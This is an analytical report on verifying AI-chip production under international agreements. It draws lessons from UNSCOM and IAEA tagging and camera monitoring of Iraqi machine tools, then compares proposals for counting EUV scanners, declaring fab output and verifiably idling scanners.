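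UNSCOM and the IAEA designed an export-import mechanism for new equipment. Both Iraq and the exporting country would report each sale, and inspectors would check the goods on arrival. UNMOVIC (2005), the commission that succeeded UNSCOM, reported that Iraq had bought some machine tools for missile projects through another ministry as cover. The exporting country's report would make such purchases harder to hide. UNSCOM expected no more than 2,000 shipments in a normal year.

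UNMOVIC (2006) wrote that import monitoring gave "a high degree of confidence" that Iraq had not diverted dual-use goods, though it had helped run the system it was judging. The system also had gaps. The Iraq Survey Group reports that computer-controlled machine tools sought for the workshop at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, were not subject to nuclear controls.

### Tagging and visiting some 155 sites

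The table gives the number of tagged items and planned monitoring protocols. It combines the 1994 figures with those in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995).

| Area | Equipment tagged | Sites with protocols, finished or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 182 items | about 30 |
| Chemical | 240 items, 40 of them later destroyed | about 50 |
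| Biological | 330 items | about 75 |

UNSCOM also tagged more than 1,300 missiles that Iraq was allowed to keep. Three times a year it inspected a random tenth of them to check that Iraq had not extended their range. By April 1995, the Baghdad center was receiving pictures from 107 remote-controlled cameras, including 41 at missile sites and 30 at chemical sites.

The resident missile inspectors made 178 inspections in the six months before that report, an average of about one a month at each of about 30 sites (own arithmetic). The first such team had only four experts, but the center had about 80 staff, and helicopters and an American U-2 aircraft photographed sites. UNSCOM expected to need $25 million for 1995 but had found money only for the first half of the year.

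### Following a flow-forming machine

UNSCOM and the IAEA both monitored flow-forming machines. UNSCOM needed to know whether the machines were making parts for long-range missiles, and the IAEA needed to know whether they were making centrifuge rotors.

Under the monitoring plans, Iraq had to declare each flow-forming machine, with its location and use. Inspectors confirmed the declaration on site and added the machine to their inventory. They then had to track its movements, because they could not tell what a flow former was making if it left a missile factory for an unknown workshop. The 1995 report cites these machines as its example of why the two bodies had to coordinate their control of machine tools.

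On later visits, inspectors could compare the work on the machine with the factory's declared product. UNSCOM had measured and photographed the main parts of Iraq's permitted missiles for reference. It also tagged newly produced missiles subject to monitoring, so inspectors could check the factory's production records against a count of finished missiles.

This kind of check works well for a finished missile but less well for a plain tube. Before 1991, a machine shop at Nassr made centrifuge parts, and IAEA inspectors later found flow-forming machines there. In August 2003 the Survey Group found four flow formers at the site, along with thousands of 81 mm aluminum tubes and an assembled rocket. The Iraqis said the site had about 90,000 rejected tubes, and that only 10 percent of the tubes made in Iraq passed inspection. Iraq could easily have hidden a few hundred good tubes among so many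 rejects, and a fab could hide working dies among its scrap in the same way.

Iraq had also tried to import high-strength aluminum tubes, and some governments suspected that it wanted them for centrifuges. According to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), inspectors made extensive visits and analyzed documents but found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything except rockets. They could not have determined the tubes' purpose by looking at a tube or at the machine that made it.

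### What inspectors found and could not settle

The baseline inspections exposed large gaps in Iraq's declarations. In January 1994 Iraq declared 35 biological sites. In April and May, inspectors found undeclared dual-use equipment, and in June another team concluded that eight undeclared sites also needed monitoring. Later visits found more equipment that Iraq should have declared. Inspectors would have missed these sites and equipment if they had checked only what Iraq declared.

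The two bodies kept looking for omissions after monitoring began. From 1996 to October 1997, they made more than 40 joint inspections of sites that had the means to do banned work, although there was no evidence that the sites were doing it, according to the IAEA (1997).

At the declared missile sites, UNSCOM found no forbidden modifications to the tagged missiles, and it said in 1995 that Iraq was cooperating fully with the monitoring. This did not show that Iraq had declared everything. UNSCOM (1997) described a policy of concealment to keep limited but significant banned capabilities. Iraq admitted acquiring many missing items but said it had destroyed them secretly, mostly in 1991 and 1992. Without records of the destruction, inspectors could not tell how many items had survived.

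In 1995, while Iraq still denied ever having had a biological weapons program, UNSCOM acknowledged that it could not be sure its biological monitoring covered everything it should. In December 1997 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said the government had decided in 1991 to deny the program and obliterate its traces. A tag can help inspectors follow a known machine, but to know whether they have tagged every machine, they also need a reliable history of what the state bought and built.

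### Twenty-three days without inspections

In late October 1997, Iraq barred Americans from UNSCOM's teams, and inspections stopped. UNSCOM's cameras were still in place, but within days Iraq had apparently moved "significant pieces" of monitored equipment out of their view, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Official Suspects Iraq of Using Halt in Inspections to Hide Equipment*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Standoff Gives Saddam Time to Play a Weapons Shell Game* reported that the equipment included devices used in missile production. Iraq said it was protecting the equipment from American air strikes and denied tampering with the cameras.

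In November 1997, some cameras showed only sandbags, and Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, did not know whether the equipment was behind them or gone. His deputy, Charles Duelfer, said in the United Nations' *UNSCOM Briefing* (1997) of November 7 that someone had switched off the lights in another place, and that when they came back on "there was nothing there". At another UN briefing six days later, Butler said that watching the remaining screens without inspections gave him no confidence. The cameras had shown that something was wrong, but inspectors had to visit to find out what.

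The inspectors returned on November 21. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997) reports that the missing equipment was back in place at every facility they had visited by then, and that they found no evidence of misuse apart from one possible case at a chemical plant. The IAEA (1997) considered it "highly unlikely" that any banned nuclear work had taken place during the 23 days, but it needed more than 40 inspections in two weeks to restore the technical basis for its monitoring.

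How much a gap in inspections matters depends on how long banned production takes. At a United Nations briefing on November 11, Butler said that two fermenters Iraq had moved could produce significant quantities of a biological weapon within a week. Iraq could therefore have made a dangerous batch and put the fermenter back before the inspectors returned. It would have needed far longer to build a working enrichment plant with a few machine tools, so the IAEA could be more confident after the same interruption. A fab that already has accelerator masks could start a large batch of wafers in 23 days but not finish it, so inspectors who returned after such a gap might still find the wafers in process.

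### What happened to the tagged machines after December 1998

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for nearly four years. A Security Council disarmament panel warned in 1999 that the longer monitoring stayed suspended, the greater the risk that Iraq would rebuild its banned programs, Inter Press Service reported. The IAEA continued to study satellite images but found that they could not replace inspections.

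When inspectors returned in November 2002, they found every critical machine tool that they had previously tagged and inspected. At a few sites, Iraq had installed new machine tools, and at a few others it had refitted machines that had not worked in 1998. Most of Iraq's industry had deteriorated because it lacked equipment and maintenance.

This was a good result for a count after so long a gap, but it showed only where the machines were, not how Iraq had used them. A flow former could have made centrifuge rotors in 2000 and still been in place, with its tag intact, in 2002. To learn how the machines had been used, the IAEA relied on other evidence. It made 237 inspections at 148 locations, copied about 4,000 pages of purchasing records, interviewed scientists and sampled Iraq's rivers for radioactive traces. By March 17, 2003, it had found no sign of a revived nuclear program, although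 it had not had time to complete its review. The Survey Group, which could search the country after the invasion, also found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart one.

The tools that had survived four years without inspectors fared much worse after the 2003 invasion. Looters took all the equipment from Al-Nida, a state company with computer-controlled lathes and milling machines. The four flow formers at Nassr were missing parts and no longer worked. UNMOVIC had tagged thousands of items, its spokesman told RFE/RL (2004), but its information dated from March 2003 and was losing value as looters and others destroyed sites. UNMOVIC (2005) had to search for the equipment with satellite images and inquiries to neighboring countries. The tags had been useful from 1998 to 2002 because the Iraqi state had kept the machines in its factories. Once nobody controlled those factories, a serial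 number could only identify a machine that someone had already found.

### What a commercial fab would lack

Inspectors in Iraq had unusually strong powers, because the Security Council had given them the right to enter any site and Iraq could not expect relief from sanctions until they were satisfied. Even so, Aziz told Butler in December 1997 that presidential sites were closed to inspectors and that they could enter civilian property only with the owner's permission. UNMOVIC thought the right to go "anywhere at anytime" was unlikely to be a model for future inspections. The owner of a commercial fab would be much better placed than Iraq to restrict inspectors, since the owner's government would probably have joined an agreement voluntarily and could negotiate limits on access to protect trade secrets.

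Fabs largely share the advantage of having few sites to inspect. Inspectors in Iraq had to watch breweries, universities and fertilizer plants because all of them had relevant equipment, while advanced scanners are used at far fewer sites. Tagging the scanners should also be manageable. Even the estimated 343 immersion scanners in Chinese-owned fabs are fewer than twice the 182 missile-related items that UNSCOM had tagged by July 1994.

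The greatest difference is that inspectors can recognize a missile more easily than an AI chip. A missile is large, and inspectors can learn a good deal about its range from its size and engine tests. Wafers move through a fab in closed carriers, so a camera beside a scanner would show much the same scene whether the fab was making phone chips or AI accelerators. Inspectors could open a carrier, but they could not always identify an AI chip from the size of the dies alone.

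High production volume also makes it harder to check items individually. UNSCOM randomly sampled a tenth of Iraq's tagged missiles, or about 130. At the working rate of 75 wafers an hour that Dylan Patel assumes, one EUV scanner makes 130 exposure passes in less than two hours (own arithmetic).

UNSCOM placed its cameras mainly where the product or its purpose became clear, such as assembly lines and engine test stands, rather than filming every lathe. UNMOVIC (2007) later proposed a less intrusive system with sensors at "critical points". In a fab, the mask store would be a better place for such monitoring than the scanner, because each product has its own masks. Inspectors would still have to know which design each mask carried, and the fab's customers would have to agree to let them find out.

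## Proposed rules for chip production in an AI agreement

Published proposals for AI agreements rely mainly on tracking chips. When they cover chipmaking tools, it is mostly to find fabs or control trade in equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, six of which would track chips from production onward. Three include fab inspections, two would cap the number of chips, and two would control exports of fab equipment. The comparison has no category for counting tools.

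### What the proposals ask of fabs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and supervise the chips that could carry them out. The coalition's technical body would coordinate the monitoring of plants "producing or potentially producing AI chips", from the fabrication of logic and memory to packaging and assembly. A plant would have to stop making AI chips if the coalition could not track them.

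The word "potentially" covers a fab that makes only phone chips today but could make accelerators. The draft leaves the definition of such a fab, and the methods for monitoring it, to an annex. It also ends monitoring once the owner has converted the fab to other products under supervision. But a fab converted from accelerators to phone chips keeps its scanners and could switch back within months, so the annex would have to treat it as "potentially producing" for as long as the scanners remain.

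The draft controls tools mainly when someone wants to sell or move them. The coalition would normally approve transfers of AI chips between members, but transfers of equipment for making the chips would need the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, whereas the equipment can produce them for many more. They worry that a country could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

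This rule has a gap for dual-use machines. The draft defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as equipment "used to fabricate, test, assemble, or package AI chips", and it lets members freely trade equipment for making other advanced chips. An EUV scanner could fall under either rule, depending on the buyer's stated purpose. The annex could close the gap by listing scanner models, regardless of which chips they are used to make.

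The coalition could also limit yearly AI chip production, to prevent states from building up "excess chip production capacity". This would reduce output but not capacity, because a fab that had to halve its accelerator production would keep all its scanners and could return to its old rate soon after its government withdrew from the agreement. Until then, the limit would still serve the draft's other purpose for it, which is to stop the state from stockpiling finished accelerators.

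The draft agreement's restrictions on research into better ways of fabricating AI chips would make tool counts more reliable. Engineers should find fewer ways to cut the number of exposure passes, so output ceilings calculated from scanner counts would go out of date more slowly.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests tracking EUV scanners to identify every fab that could make advanced chips. This requires only a list of the scanners' locations, not a record of what they print. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes restricting access to EUV scanners, but its fab inspectors would check output, to confirm that a fab makes no more than a set number of chips, or only authorized designs.

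*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* comes closer to using capacity as evidence. Inspectors would check a fab's claimed capacity with inventory audits, cameras and employee interviews. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote it, rate such inspections as highly feasible within a year. They are less confident about tracking EUV scanners and raw materials along the supply chain, which they think would take one to three years.

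In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker considers a fab that lists its machines truthfully but under-reports what they make. Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power supplies, checking the fab's purchases of materials, and monitoring its exits. To find machines missing from the list, inspectors would search the fab and compare the building with its declared design. Baker also reviews the four countries where the IAEA investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main prompt in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and inspectors in Iraq had exceptional powers. Inspectors checking whether a list of scanners is complete would probably need similar tips or powers.

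### A fab with 20 scanners

Suppose a state has one advanced fab with 20 of ASML's NXE:3800E scanners. The fab uses eight for AI accelerators and 12 for phone chips. As in the single-scanner example, each scanner is rated at 220 wafers an hour. A wafer takes 20 EUV passes and has room for 64 accelerator dies, and each accelerator uses two dies. In practice the scanners run at Patel's working rate of 75 wafers an hour with 90 percent uptime, and 70 percent of the accelerator dies work.

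| | Scanners | Accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|
| Declared output | 8 | 5.3 million |
| Output at the same rate if all made accelerators | 20 | 13.2 million |
| Theoretical ceiling | 20 | 61.7 million |

The other 12 scanners process about 355,000 wafers of phone chips a year, enough for roughly 200 million working processors if 90 percent of the dies are good.

Suppose the state converts all 12 to accelerators. The fab already makes the product, so assume it needs one month for extra copies of the masks, three months to process the first wafers, and one month for packaging and testing. The first additional accelerators arrive after five months. By the end of the year there are 4.6 million, on top of the declared 5.3 million. A three-month delay would instead yield 6 million additional accelerators, and a six-month delay would yield 4 million.

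These figures assume that packaging and memory supply can grow to two and a half times their declared level. If neither could grow at all, the state would end the year with about 10.6 million extra good dies in storage and no extra accelerators.

Inspectors would count the same 20 scanners throughout the conversion. The first sign would be new masks, followed a month later by a rise in accelerator wafer starts. Additional dies would reach packaging after four months.

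### The case for counting tools

The best reason to count scanners is that agreements can fail. Once a state expels inspectors, output records no longer show what its fabs make, but its tools still limit how much they can make. If the state in the example had agreed to own only eight scanners, all already making accelerators, it would have no phone-chip lines to convert after withdrawing. It could run the eight harder, but any further increase would require new scanners. ASML has nearly sold out of these through 2027, and other governments could block their sale.

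A tool count also does not require trusting the operator about what the scanners print. Inspectors could check the serial numbers of 20 large machines without seeing a mask or a wafer. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance to verifying the production of advanced chips, because it could expose the trade secrets that keep TSMC and Nvidia ahead of their competitors. If they are right, a tool count may be the only evidence from inside a fab that states would share at first.

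Tool records could become more useful over time. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can hide a fab for frontier AI chips today, because such a fab is too large and complex. But if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, a smaller and simpler fab might be enough. They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, so that such a fab would be harder to build in secret.

### The case for monitoring output

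Suppose the agreement allows the fab 6 million accelerators a year. The fab declares 5.3 million, so it complies. It could break the limit by switching slightly more than one scanner's work from phone chips to accelerators. Inspectors could not detect this switch from the scanner count, which puts the ceiling at 61.7 million. The count alone could prove compliance only if the fab kept a single scanner, because the ceiling for two is 6.2 million. At its working rate, that scanner would make about 660,000 accelerators a year, a ninth of what the agreement allows, and the fab would make no phone chips.

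Idle tools also complicate counts. A fab may leave scanners idle because demand is weak, other equipment has not arrived or it wants spares. Treating every idle scanner as a threat would penalize ordinary business, but ignoring them could let a state build up a reserve and give the same reasons for it. Output records are fairer to the owner, who would not have to justify spare capacity as long as production stayed within the limit.

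Finished accelerators are also fairly easy to recognize. Scher and colleagues point to their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. They concede that a chip's outward appearance reveals little about what it can do, so inspectors might have to test some chips or look inside the package.

Tracking chips works only if it starts before the operator can mislabel them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider chip tracking sufficient today, partly because, they argue, hidden fabs are infeasible. That argument is convincing for fabs with EUV scanners, but the operator of a known fab could pass off accelerator wafers as phone wafers and send the dies to an unmonitored packaging plant. As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten would halt the production of new chips. In this example, that could prevent the production of 200 million phone processors a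 year unless inspectors could tell the two products apart.

An agreement that limits yearly output therefore needs output records, and one that limits what a state could do after withdrawing needs a tool count. The MIRI draft aims to do both, so its annex would need both kinds of evidence.

### A declaration that joins tools and output

The table sets out five records that a fab could declare together. Each has a weakness that inspectors can partly cover with another.

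| Record | What it proves if accurate | How a state could falsify it | What it could reveal to competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools by model and state | The ceiling, and how much capacity is idle | Omit a scanner, hide an upgrade or list a working machine as broken | Expansion plans and the mix of machines |
| Scanner logs | How many passes each scanner made | Alter the counter or log production as engineering tests | Speed, downtime and light dose |
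| Wafer starts by product | How much capacity goes to accelerators | Mislabel wafers or start undeclared ones | Customers' orders and unreleased products |
| Mask sets | Which products the fab can print | Keep an undeclared copy or register an accelerator's masks as a phone chip's | The chip design |
| Dies sent to packaging | The most accelerators those dies could yield | Report good dies as scrap or send them to an undeclared plant | Yield |

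In a steady month, the 20-scanner fab would declare roughly these amounts:

| Entry | Amount |
|---|---|
| Accelerator wafers started | 19,700 |
| Phone wafers started | 29,600 |
| Passes these wafers need, at 20 each | 986,000 |
| Passes in the scanner logs | 986,000 |
| Good accelerator dies sent to packaging | 883,000 |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar comparison for data centers, with uses of AI chips in place of a fab's exposure passes. Inspectors would check that the declared uses add up to the total they expect from power meters and other sensors.

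The passes will never match exactly. If inspectors accepted 5 percent of them as tests and repeated exposures without checking, the fab could hide one scanner's worth of production, or about 660,000 accelerators a year. Inspectors would therefore also need to examine some of the test wafers.

Mislabeling wafers would not disturb the balance. Suppose one in 12 "phone" wafers carries accelerators, which would also yield about 660,000 accelerators a year. Inspectors who opened 35 randomly chosen carriers of "phone" wafers would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one with accelerators, because the chance that none of the 35 has them is (11/12)³⁵, or about 5 percent. The inspectors would have to choose the carriers themselves, for example by arriving at a scanner unannounced and taking the next one, because otherwise the operator could hide the mislabeled wafers.

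Harack and colleagues raise an objection to inspecting the chips themselves. Nobody knows how to check all of an advanced chip's transistors without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. This is a serious obstacle to ruling out a hidden backdoor in every chip, but it matters much less for counting accelerators. To count them, inspectors only have to recognize the type of product, and losing 35 wafers to destructive tests would have little effect on a fab that starts 49,000 a month.

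Masks contain the most sensitive information in the declaration, so inspectors should not read their patterns routinely. Inspectors could instead tag each mask, monitor where the masks are stored and check that the mask in a scanner matches the log. Someone would still have to confirm once what each set of masks prints. For reviews of chip designs, Scher and Thiergart suggest a small group of experts from each country, working under strict security. The same group could examine the masks.

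The fab could protect its scanner logs with cryptographic commitments, which Harack and colleagues describe for data centers. A commitment is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. Each day, the fab would send inspectors the code for that day's log and keep the log itself. During a visit, inspectors would choose a few days at random, read those logs on site and check them against the codes. Most of the fab's performance data would stay private, and the operator couldn't rewrite a log after learning which days the inspectors had chosen. A log could still be false from the start, so inspectors would need their own pass counters on at least some scanners.

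If the fab reported a yield of 70 percent but achieved 75, each year it could hide enough good dies among its scrap to make 380,000 accelerators. Testing a sample of the rejects would expose this, but it would also show inspectors the true yield, which chipmakers guard closely.

Employees may know what a fab is hiding in its records, since mislabeling a product every month requires help from people who order masks, schedule wafers and test dies. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, but caution that the programs' success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are.

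### Whether a scanner can be verifiably idled

A state with more scanners than it needs might agree to idle some of them instead of giving them up. Existing proposals offer only partial models for this. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, owners must power off AI hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors then continuously confirm that it stays off. The draft's definition of AI hardware covers chips, networking equipment, power supplies and cooling, but not scanners.

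*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes verifying the shutdown of whole fabs with satellite images and electricity monitoring. Neither method would work well for confirming that 12 scanners are idle in a fab where eight others are running, because the building would still look busy and use a lot of power. Inspectors would have to check each scanner separately.

Verification could start with seals on the openings through which wafers and masks enter chipmaking tools. Simple seals may be good enough. Harack and colleagues mention using adhesive glitter and photographs to identify chips, and a random pattern of glitter across an opening would be similarly hard to restore after someone broke it. The number of seals would be manageable, since the IAEA has more than 23,000 in place at nuclear facilities.

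A power meter on the supply to an EUV scanner's laser would provide a second check. The scanner makes its light by firing this powerful laser at droplets of tin, so the meter would show whether the machine could be exposing wafers. The owner could leave the rest of the scanner powered to keep its vacuum and temperature steady. Inspectors would also have to look for a second power line to the laser.

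ASML's service records could expose a restart that the seals and meters failed to detect. A scanner that produces no light uses no tin, and its mirrors should wear much less. If the fab ordered as many parts for eight running scanners as it once did for 20, inspectors would have reason to ask where the parts were going. The fab could explain some of the excess as spares.

Seals, meters and records can reveal a restart quickly, but they do not delay it. To delay a restart, inspectors would have to remove something from the machine. The table below gives estimates of how much each method would reduce the number of additional accelerators in the first year. The estimates assume that all 12 scanners restart together, that the fab makes new masks in the meantime, and that the first accelerators arrive four months after wafers start. The restart times are also assumptions, although six months matches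 Intel's figure for assembling one of ASML's newest EUV scanners.

| State of the 12 scanners | Restart time | Additional accelerators in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off, with or without seals | 1 week | 4.6 million |
| Laser or main mirror in inspectors' custody | 3 months | 3.3 million |
| In crates | 6 months | 1.3 million |
| Projection optics destroyed | Over a year | None |

On these assumptions, a restart would have to take at least eight months to prevent the state from gaining any accelerators within a year, so even crating the scanners would not be enough. In practice, a shortage of engineers might delay the state much longer. Intel needed 250 engineers to assemble one machine, so a state would need 3,000 to assemble 12 at once, or six years with a single team of 250. An older EUV model may take less work, but few people outside ASML know how to assemble one.

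A state could get around the removal of lasers or mirrors by keeping spares. It would need some for the eight running scanners, and might have bought more before the agreement began. Inspectors would therefore have to count these parts, as they counted centrifuge rotors in Iran. Scher and colleagues propose a suitable rule for AI chips, under which broken and surplus chips count as working until the coalition certifies their destruction. If the same rule applied to scanner parts, a fab could not keep a working mirror out of the count by reporting it as broken.

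Harack and colleagues warn that a state leaving an agreement might seize any resources on its territory. Storing the parts abroad, perhaps with ASML, would prevent that. But the owner would then depend on a foreign government to get them back, and a state that doubted the agreement would last might not accept this.

Waiting for the idle scanners to become obsolete would take too long. Baker suggests a compulsory storage period for surplus AI chips, so that they are out of date by the time anyone could divert them. Scanners stay useful much longer. ASML announced the NXT:1980Di in 2015, and Chinese chipmakers still buy machines of that family to make advanced chips.
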